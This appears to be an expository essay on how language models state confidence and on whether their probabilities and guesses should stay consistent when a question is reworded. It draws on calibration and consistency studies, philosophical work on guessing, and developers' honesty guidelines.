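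In a second experiment with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident when the opening expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that honestly states 62% confidence can therefore still mislead people by adding a long justification.

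To test the effect of matching wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only people's estimates from cases where the two matched, such as an "I am not sure" explanation for a low-confidence answer. These estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though the models' own confidence was generally still better calibrated.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and wording matched to the model's confidence didn't make these more accurate. Most participants weren't experts, and they could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. When they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Someone who could look up the answer might benefit more from the warning, but the researchers didn't test that.

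In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared how confident a model's wording sounds with how often its answers are right. They had people rate the confidence expressed by thousands of hedged sentences, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. On a hard set of factual questions, the confidence conveyed by GPT-5 mini's normal wording had a calibration error of 0.48. Telling it to hedge when uncertain lowered the error to 0.34. On two easier sets, the error fell from 0.25 to 0.21 and from 0.29 to 0.23.

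On those easier sets, hedges were also better calibrated than the percentages GPT-5 mini gave on request, which had errors of 0.32 and 0.33. But the percentages better separated right answers from wrong ones (74% against 60%, and 79% against 67%). A developer who replaced percentages with more natural wording would lose some information about which answers are right.

These results describe an average reader, and real readers disagree. Tao and colleagues started with 50,000 ratings, discarded any that were too far from the average for the intended level of confidence, and kept 12,762. Many of the discarded ratings were probably careless, but a filter like this also removes genuine differences in interpretation.

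Eikema and colleagues' range of 55% to 70% for "likely" is based on a review of how people typically use such words, so an individual reader may take the word differently. In the studies of "possible" that Ulmer and colleagues cite, readers took the word to mean 42% on average, but individual readings varied widely.

Context also changes how people interpret expressions of uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which "possible" suggested a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the conditions were equally common, because deafness is more serious. People also hedge to be polite, especially with someone of higher status, so a user may take "I think" as courtesy rather than doubt. A percentage avoids some of these problems, but readers who aren't comfortable with numbers may misinterpret it.

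### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes all three demands. On calibration, it asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, which concerns accuracy. It also tells Claude not to convey beliefs with more or less confidence "than it actually has", which is faithfulness. If Claude had 90% confidence in a claim that its evidence made only 40% likely, no stated number could satisfy both demands unless Claude's own confidence changed.

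The constitution also forbids Claude to try to create false impressions, including by selective emphasis or statements that are only technically true. This rule is about what Claude tries to do, so it doesn't clearly cover a long explanation that accidentally makes a reader too confident. Too much hedging can also be a violation, because deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people count as "epistemic cowardice".

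Anthropic mostly treats Claude's answers as assertions. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, a rule close to the belief norm. The rule doesn't apply to *performative assertions*, which both Claude and the user know don't directly express Claude's views, such as a persuasive essay the user requests. Claude may also explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes clear that the explanation is given within tarot's framework.

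The honesty section has no separate category for guesses. If a user asks for a guess, the reply expresses Claude's view about which answer is most likely, but the user knows that Claude isn't vouching for it. The rule about confidence still applies, so Claude shouldn't make a guess sound like more than a guess. Both rules presuppose that Claude has beliefs and matching degrees of confidence. On this reading, a stated confidence is a report of the model's own state.

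OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates lying from failing to express uncertainty. According to thezvi's list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the second version, from February 2025, made "Do not lie" a user-level rule but "Express uncertainty" only a guideline. Guidelines have the lowest of the document's five levels of authority.

In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong, and the unqualified answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. An acceptable reply gives orthostatic hypotension as the typical cause, lists other possible causes and explains when to see a doctor. The example belongs to a rule about medical, legal and financial advice, but it fits the assertion reading because the model has grounds for a claim about what usually causes this kind of dizziness, but not for a diagnosis of this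 user.

The same version mentions ChatGPT's disclaimer that users should check important facts, but users can't tell from a general warning which answers are guesses.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the August 18, 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The new heading resembles Askell and colleagues' demand that an assistant be honest about what it can do. OpenAI also says that the document is partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go", not a claim that its models already meet it.

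Under OpenAI's approach, a model could meet a requirement to express uncertainty by hedging whenever its answers to similar questions are often wrong, even if it has no confidence of its own. OpenAI's approach therefore fits the estimate reading better than Anthropic's rule does. The difference matters when a model answers "David Fincher" without qualification at 62% confidence. By Anthropic's standard, the model has conveyed more confidence than it has. By the rules in the February 2025 list, it probably hasn't lied, since Fincher is its best answer, but it has ignored a guideline.

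## Should confidence stay the same when the question is rephrased?

Suppose someone asks Latif's friend where he will go to law school, and she guesses Yale, the most probable of the four schools. Someone else asks her whether he will go to Yale, and she guesses that he won't. Her credences are the same both times, 38% for Yale and 62% for the other three schools together. A language model that gave both answers would look inconsistent, but whether it is depends on how we interpret them.

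### Why the best guess changes

Dorst and Mandelkern treat guessing as a relation between a person, a question and an answer. The friend therefore has one guess about where Latif will go and another about whether he will go to Yale. On their formula, the value of a guess depends on its probability and on the share of the listed answers that it rules out. That share changes with the list:

| Guess | "Where will Latif go?" | "Will Latif go to Yale?" |
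|---|---|---|
| Yale | $0.38 \cdot J^{3/4}$ | $0.38 \cdot J^{1/2}$ |
| Not Yale | $0.62 \cdot J^{1/4}$ | $0.62 \cdot J^{1/2}$ |

With four schools on the list, "Yale" is the better guess when $J$ is above about 2.66, because it is much more informative. With two answers on the list, each rules out only the other, so they are equally informative and the more probable one is the better guess whatever $J$ is.

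An earlier question can also affect how a later one is answered. If the friend has just guessed "Yale" and someone asks, "So you think he'll go to Yale?", she can naturally say yes. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that this is because the question of where he will go is still under discussion. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has guessed "Yale" could fairly answer "yes" to the second question in the same conversation and "no" to it in a new one.

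### Teague's puzzle

In *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, Teague doubts that guessing Latif won't go to Yale is compatible with guessing "Yale" when asked where he will go. People often investigate a large question by splitting it into yes-or-no questions. A detective who can't tell who the murderer is may ask whether it was the butler, and a skilled player of Twenty Questions can tell apart more than a million possibilities this way. Teague calls this strategy "divide and conquer", and he thinks it makes sense only if our answers to the parts constrain our answer to the whole.

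He also points out that it would be odd to say, "My guess is that he won't go to Yale, but I wonder whether he'll go to Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU." The speaker seems to rule out Yale and then treat it as a possibility again.

Holguín, and later Dorst and Mandelkern, reply that a guess is always relative to a question. "Yale" can be the right guess about one question and "not Yale" about another, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. If the guesses still sound contradictory, perhaps speakers lose track of which question each one answers.

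Teague finds this implausible because the speaker of the odd sentence has just mentioned both questions. He also notes that "Latif will go to Yale" answers both, so anyone who gives it as a guess about where Latif will go has already taken a position on whether he will go to Yale. But Teague agrees that each guess seems right on its own, and he doesn't offer a solution.

The trouble with requiring the guesses to agree is that the friend could then hardly guess at all. Her best guess about each school, taken separately, is "no":

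| Question | Best guess | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Will he go to Yale? | No | 62% |
| Will he go to Harvard? | No | 70% |
| Will he go to Stanford? | No | 80% |
| Will he go to NYU? | No | 88% |

If she had to answer the larger question consistently with these four guesses, she would have to rule out every school, even though she is certain he will go to one of them.

Divide and conquer also makes sense without this requirement. Smaller questions are useful because they are easier to investigate, and only the evidence carries over to the larger question. If the friend asks about Yale and learns that Latif has turned it down, her credence in Harvard rises to 30/62, or 48%, and "Harvard" becomes her best single-school guess. Twenty Questions works because the other player supplies true answers, and it would fail if the questioner had to guess them.

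This doesn't explain the odd sentence. Perhaps naming all four schools makes the longer list relevant, and "not Yale" is a poor guess for that list.

If software splits a user's question into yes-or-no parts for a language model and collects only the model's guesses, it may get "no" for every part. Collecting a probability for each part avoids this problem.

### Estimates and assertions have to agree

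A stated percentage gets no such freedom. If it estimates the truth-value of "Latif will go to Yale", it should be 38% whether the question is "Where?" or "Yale or not?", because the truth of the sentence doesn't depend on which other answers someone has listed. Estimates for related sentences also have to fit together:

- A statement and its negation must add up to 1, so "not Yale" gets 62%.
- Mutually exclusive answers that cover every possibility must add up to 1.
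- "A and B" can't be more probable than A or than B.

De Finetti's result about Brier penalties gives a reason to follow these rules. If a set of numbers breaks them, some other set scores better however things turn out.

Assertions should not contradict each other. If a model flatly tells one user that Latif will go to Yale and another that he won't, one statement is false, which breaks the truth norm. The model can't know both, so it also breaks the knowledge norm. Dorst and Mandelkern's weaker norm seems to allow "He'll go to Yale" in one conversation and "He won't" in another, because they think beliefs are best guesses. That is a serious problem if listeners pass these statements on without the question that prompted them. Stating the probabilities removes the conflict, because "Yale, at 38%" and "not Yale, at 62%" express the same credences.

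If we read token probabilities as expectations about text, rewording a question can change them because it changes the text the model has to continue. Suppose people answered "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "yes" to its opposite 55% of the time. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would give "yes" those two probabilities. They add up to 115%, which would be a mistake only if we read them as the chances that the two statements are true.

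So whether an answer may change depends on the reading and on what the new wording changes:

| What changes | Example | Guess | Estimate | Expectation about text | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words | "Which law school will Latif choose?" | Should stay | Should stay | May change | Should stay |
| The list of answers becomes finer or coarser | "Will Latif go to Yale?" | May change | Yale stays at 38% | May change | May be more or less specific, but not contradictory |
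| The wording implies new evidence | "Where will Latif go, now that Yale has cut his scholarship?" | May change | May change | May change | May change |
| The wording names a new speaker | "A classmate says Latif chose NYU. Where will he go?" | May change if the speaker's word is evidence | Same condition | May change | Same condition |

It isn't always obvious which row a rewording belongs in. "Isn't he going to Yale?" has the same two possible answers as "Is he going to Yale?", but it suggests that the person asking expects a yes.

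### Linda the bank teller

In a famous psychology experiment, many people seem to violate the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. They read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*.

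Dorst and Mandelkern propose that people who make this choice are rating the descriptions by their quality as guesses, not by their probability. We can apply their formula to four possibilities: Linda is or isn't a bank teller, and is or isn't an active feminist. "Bank teller" rules out two of the four, and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she is an active feminist if she is one. The longer description has a probability of 4%. At $J = 5$, it scores $0.04 \cdot 5^{3/4} \approx 0.13$, and the shorter one scores $0.05 \cdot 5^{1/2} \approx 0.11$. The longer description scores higher whenever $J$ is above about 2.44, because it adds a lot of information for a small loss of probability.

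Dorst and Mandelkern think that choosing "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" to describe Linda is often no mistake, depending on how the question is framed. If someone asks "What do you think Linda does these days?", an informative answer is welcome. If the question is which description is more probable, choosing the longer one is an understandable mistake. Wanting to be informative is no excuse when people give percentages. Someone who gives 4% to "bank teller" and 5% to "feminist bank teller" is mistaken, because the two estimates can't both be right. It is also no excuse when only truth counts. If Linda's friend wins $10 for picking a true description, the extra detail can only lower her chance of winning.

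For language models, memory is another possible explanation, because the puzzle appears in many texts. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave older models ten questions that psychologists use to reveal biased beliefs in people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. The improvement could reflect better reasoning or better recall of well-known questions.

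Tests with altered wording can help distinguish these. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev had to choose the more probable of two statements: that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original version and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version, where it gave the correct answer an average probability below 3%. Swapping the order of the options never changed Jev's choice, but in the original version it lowered the probability of the correct answer from 94% to 87%.

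A preference for informative answers doesn't explain this well, because the original version also included a more informative statement and Jev rejected it every time. Jev may have recognized the original version but not the edited one.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found a similar weakness in eight models. The models averaged 96% accuracy on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised the familiar wording of a problem, and by up to 34% when they added a misleading suggestion. Disguising a problem doesn't change the problem or its possible answers, so no interpretation of the new wording justifies a different answer.

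A model should sometimes change its answer when a question is reworded. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda puzzle that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then gives the options that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement. The second option is certain, so a model that still answered "bank teller" would be wrong. A test that treated this version as a paraphrase of the original would penalize models for correctly changing their answer.

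### Forecasts that don't add up

We can't yet check a forecast about 2028 against the outcome, but we can check now whether it is consistent with other forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, and used a language model to generate negations, paraphrases and combinations of them. They then asked each forecasting model to give a probability for each version separately. They tested most models on 500 sets of related questions for each of ten consistency rules.

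They measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader who sells a $1 bet on each at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers used a more elaborate market, in which the guaranteed profit from giving probability $a$ to a statement and $b$ to its negation is

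$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The profit is zero when $a + b = 1$. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, and the researchers counted any profit of at least that size as a violation. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by 10 points, the profit is more than five times as large, because the same gap produces a larger profit when a probability is close to 0% or 100%.

Here are some results for the questions from forecasting websites. The violations are by OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. The last column gives the correlation, across several forecasters, between inconsistency and Brier score.

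| Check | Rule | Violations | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same number | 56% | 0.57 |
| Conjunction | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 0.68 |
| Conditional | A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 |

The conjunction rule is easier to satisfy because it allows a range. If a model's confidence is 60% in A and 70% in B, its confidence in "A and B" can be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

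These outputs are probabilities, so a preference for informative guesses can't justify the violations. Some violations may not be caused by rewording, since the probability a model gives can also vary between runs of the same prompt. A few of the generated pairs may also have differed in meaning, although a language model screened them for this.

Consistency is also only a rough guide to accuracy. On the news questions, the correlation for negation was −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters tended to have slightly worse Brier scores. A model that gives 50% for every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve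 accuracy or consistency on other rules.

### "Is it X?" and "Is it not X?"

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, separated the effect of wording from random variation by repeating their questions. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of them correct. In 100 items, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with the answers "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive". For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. For each item, they also asked which of the three labels applied.

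They compared Jev with two measures of confidence from the open model Qwen3.8-27B: the token probability of "yes" relative to "no", and a stated probability.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in "X" plus "not X" | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "no" to both (of 480) | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both (of 480) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
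| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | about 1.03 |

Random variation would produce an average error of only about 0.013 for Jev, so most of its inconsistency is real. The study included no plain paraphrases for comparison, so some of the inconsistency may still reflect sensitivity to phrasing in general.

If we read the outputs as guesses, some of the patterns in these data are not failures. Suppose a model gives the three labels 40%, 35% and 25%. It should guess "no" when asked whether each label applies, but name the first label when asked which one applies. This is Latif's case again, and it would be wrong for a test to mark these answers as contradictory.

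A model should not answer "no" to both "Is it X?" and "Is it not X?". Both questions have the same two possible answers, X and not-X, so the rephrasing doesn't justify a different guess. Qwen's token probabilities favored "no" for both questions in 41% of pairs. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from another, they averaged 0.11 for "it is" and 0.42 for "it is not". These are bad estimates because they should add up to 1, although they could still be reasonable predictions of how a text would continue.

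Jev's numbers for a label also differed by 0.09 on average between "Is it X?" and "Which one is it?" They should have matched, because every question in this study listed the three labels and said that exactly one applied. Jev's developer warns that a yes-or-no probability is absolute while a choice probability is relative to the options on offer, but that would justify a difference only if the options left something out.

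### Whose answer is it?

A model can legitimately change its estimate when the rephrased question names a speaker, because what people say is evidence. How much the estimate should change depends on how reliable the speaker is.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested this with short descriptions of situations. In a case of this kind, the ground is wet and passers-by carry umbrellas, so it has probably rained, but news of a nearby water festival should lower that probability. The models gave a probability before and after receiving such a piece of information, which was introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study covered 15 combinations of model and settings, each with 120 or 240 situations.

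When the information was presented as something learned, the probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. When it was presented as hearsay, they moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15 cases. With gpt-6.1-sol, for example, evidence against a claim lowered its probability by 24.7 points when learned and by 16.5 when presented as hearsay. A smaller change is sensible when the source is anonymous. However, the models Jhang checked for this also moved in the wrong direction slightly more often with hearsay (11.7% versus 9.2% for gpt-6.1-sol), which would make sense only if the speaker tended to be wrong.

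Jhang also varied the answer format for the same situation and evidence. The models gave either one probability or five weighted ones, which Jhang averaged. When OLMo-2-7B gave one probability, 42% of its answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. When it gave five, only 5% were that extreme, and the evidence moved its answers by about 6 points on average, down from 20. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of extreme answers fell from 25% to 14%, and the average movement from 25.3 points to 22.8. Nothing about the question justifies these differences, so at least one format must distort the estimate. The study can't show which, because the data include only the direction in which each piece of evidence should move the probability, not how far.

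An answer can also be attributed to the model itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared models' confidence in the same multiple-choice answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. These are the average increases in confidence when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
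|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The effect on the stated percentage ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B.

A model might reasonably be more confident in an answer it sees in its own earlier reply, because it could infer that it had good reasons for giving it. The researchers suggest something similar, that the model treats its own process for producing answers as reliable. This inference also complicates the finding that a model's confidences in the four options add up to far more than 100% when each is shown as its own answer. Even a coherent reasoner's ratings need not add up to 100% in this case, because each rating came with different apparent evidence ("I chose A", "I chose B").

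But the extra confidence was undeserved, because the researchers had inserted the options themselves, so the label "own answer" carried no information about which was right. Calibration error was 10 to 26 points higher with that label, depending on the measure. The defence also doesn't explain why the totals still exceeded 100% when the answers were presented as the user's. The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right.

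Models can also react to evidence that should make no difference. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave older models science questions with various passages. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose appropriately, from 85% without a passage to 94% with one that supported the right answer. With a passage from an unrelated question, it fell to 71%. Accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the irrelevant text seems to have interfered with answering the question, not just lowered the stated confidence. Passages from reputable sources led to higher confidence than passages from anonymous ones, but not always to better accuracy.

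### Do these rules apply to language models at all?

We could accept all these results and still deny that a model has done anything irrational. A toaster has no consistent view of Latif's plans, but that doesn't make it irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call such things *arational*, meaning that the rules of rationality don't apply to them, so they can't break those rules.

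Hofweber and colleagues test whether norms of rationality apply to a system by asking whether it has beliefs, and they hold that a belief is a state whose standard of success is truth. Someone who believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, but she can imagine it without making any mistake. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained succeed when they help it predict text. This would be true even if those states represented the world, since a false but simple picture of the world might predict text better than a true one. The text is also full of contradictions, so requiring the model to be coherent would interfere with predicting it. They conclude that such models are generally arational.

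Later training can change this. If developers reward true answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and some of them can count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so at least one of them fails at that function. Hofweber and colleagues rely on Joyce's accuracy argument for the laws of probability to cover degrees of belief, and they think it applies to a model trained for truthfulness just as it does to a person.

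Testing whether a model's confidence stays the same when a question is rephrased requires a definition of the model's credence. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and dividing the total probability of replies that agree by the total probability of replies that agree or disagree. Keeling and Street considered the same ratio and objected that it ignores hedged replies such as "Probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave these replies out on purpose. A hedge is supposed to match the speaker's credence, and we can only check whether it does by measuring the credence separately.

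By design, the definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in $p$ and not-$p$ add up to 1, because a rule of rationality has to be one that a model could break. Li and colleagues' token measure is a simplified version of the definition's ratio, limited to "yes" and "no", and by this measure Qwen often broke the rule. Qwen's stated probabilities erred in the opposite direction, with "yes" to both questions more common than "no" to both. Anyone who adopts the definition therefore has to explain why the ratio, rather than the stated number, shows what the model believes.

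The cause of an inconsistency may be unclear. A model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness is subject to two conflicting standards. Its inconsistent answers might be a failure of rationality, or they might show that it learned the text well. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. They report that in such work, a model's probabilities seem to follow the degree of inconsistency in its data.

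They also argue that rules for changing credences don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. People get evidence by observing the world or by learning from others. This argument is the least convincing part of their case, because being told about a water festival in a prompt looks much like learning from others, and the models in Jhang's study mostly responded to that information as evidence.

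We can apply the rules for estimates without settling whether a model has beliefs. A kitchen scale has no beliefs, but if it gives two different weights for the same bag of flour, at least one of them is wrong. Li and colleagues consider a similar case, in which software flags a claim when its probability passes a threshold. If the probability depends on whether the question contains "not", so does the decision. They advise against mixing probabilities from different forms of question in one rule. When the possible answers form a complete list, they recommend asking which one applies, because Jev's probabilities for that question always add up to 1.
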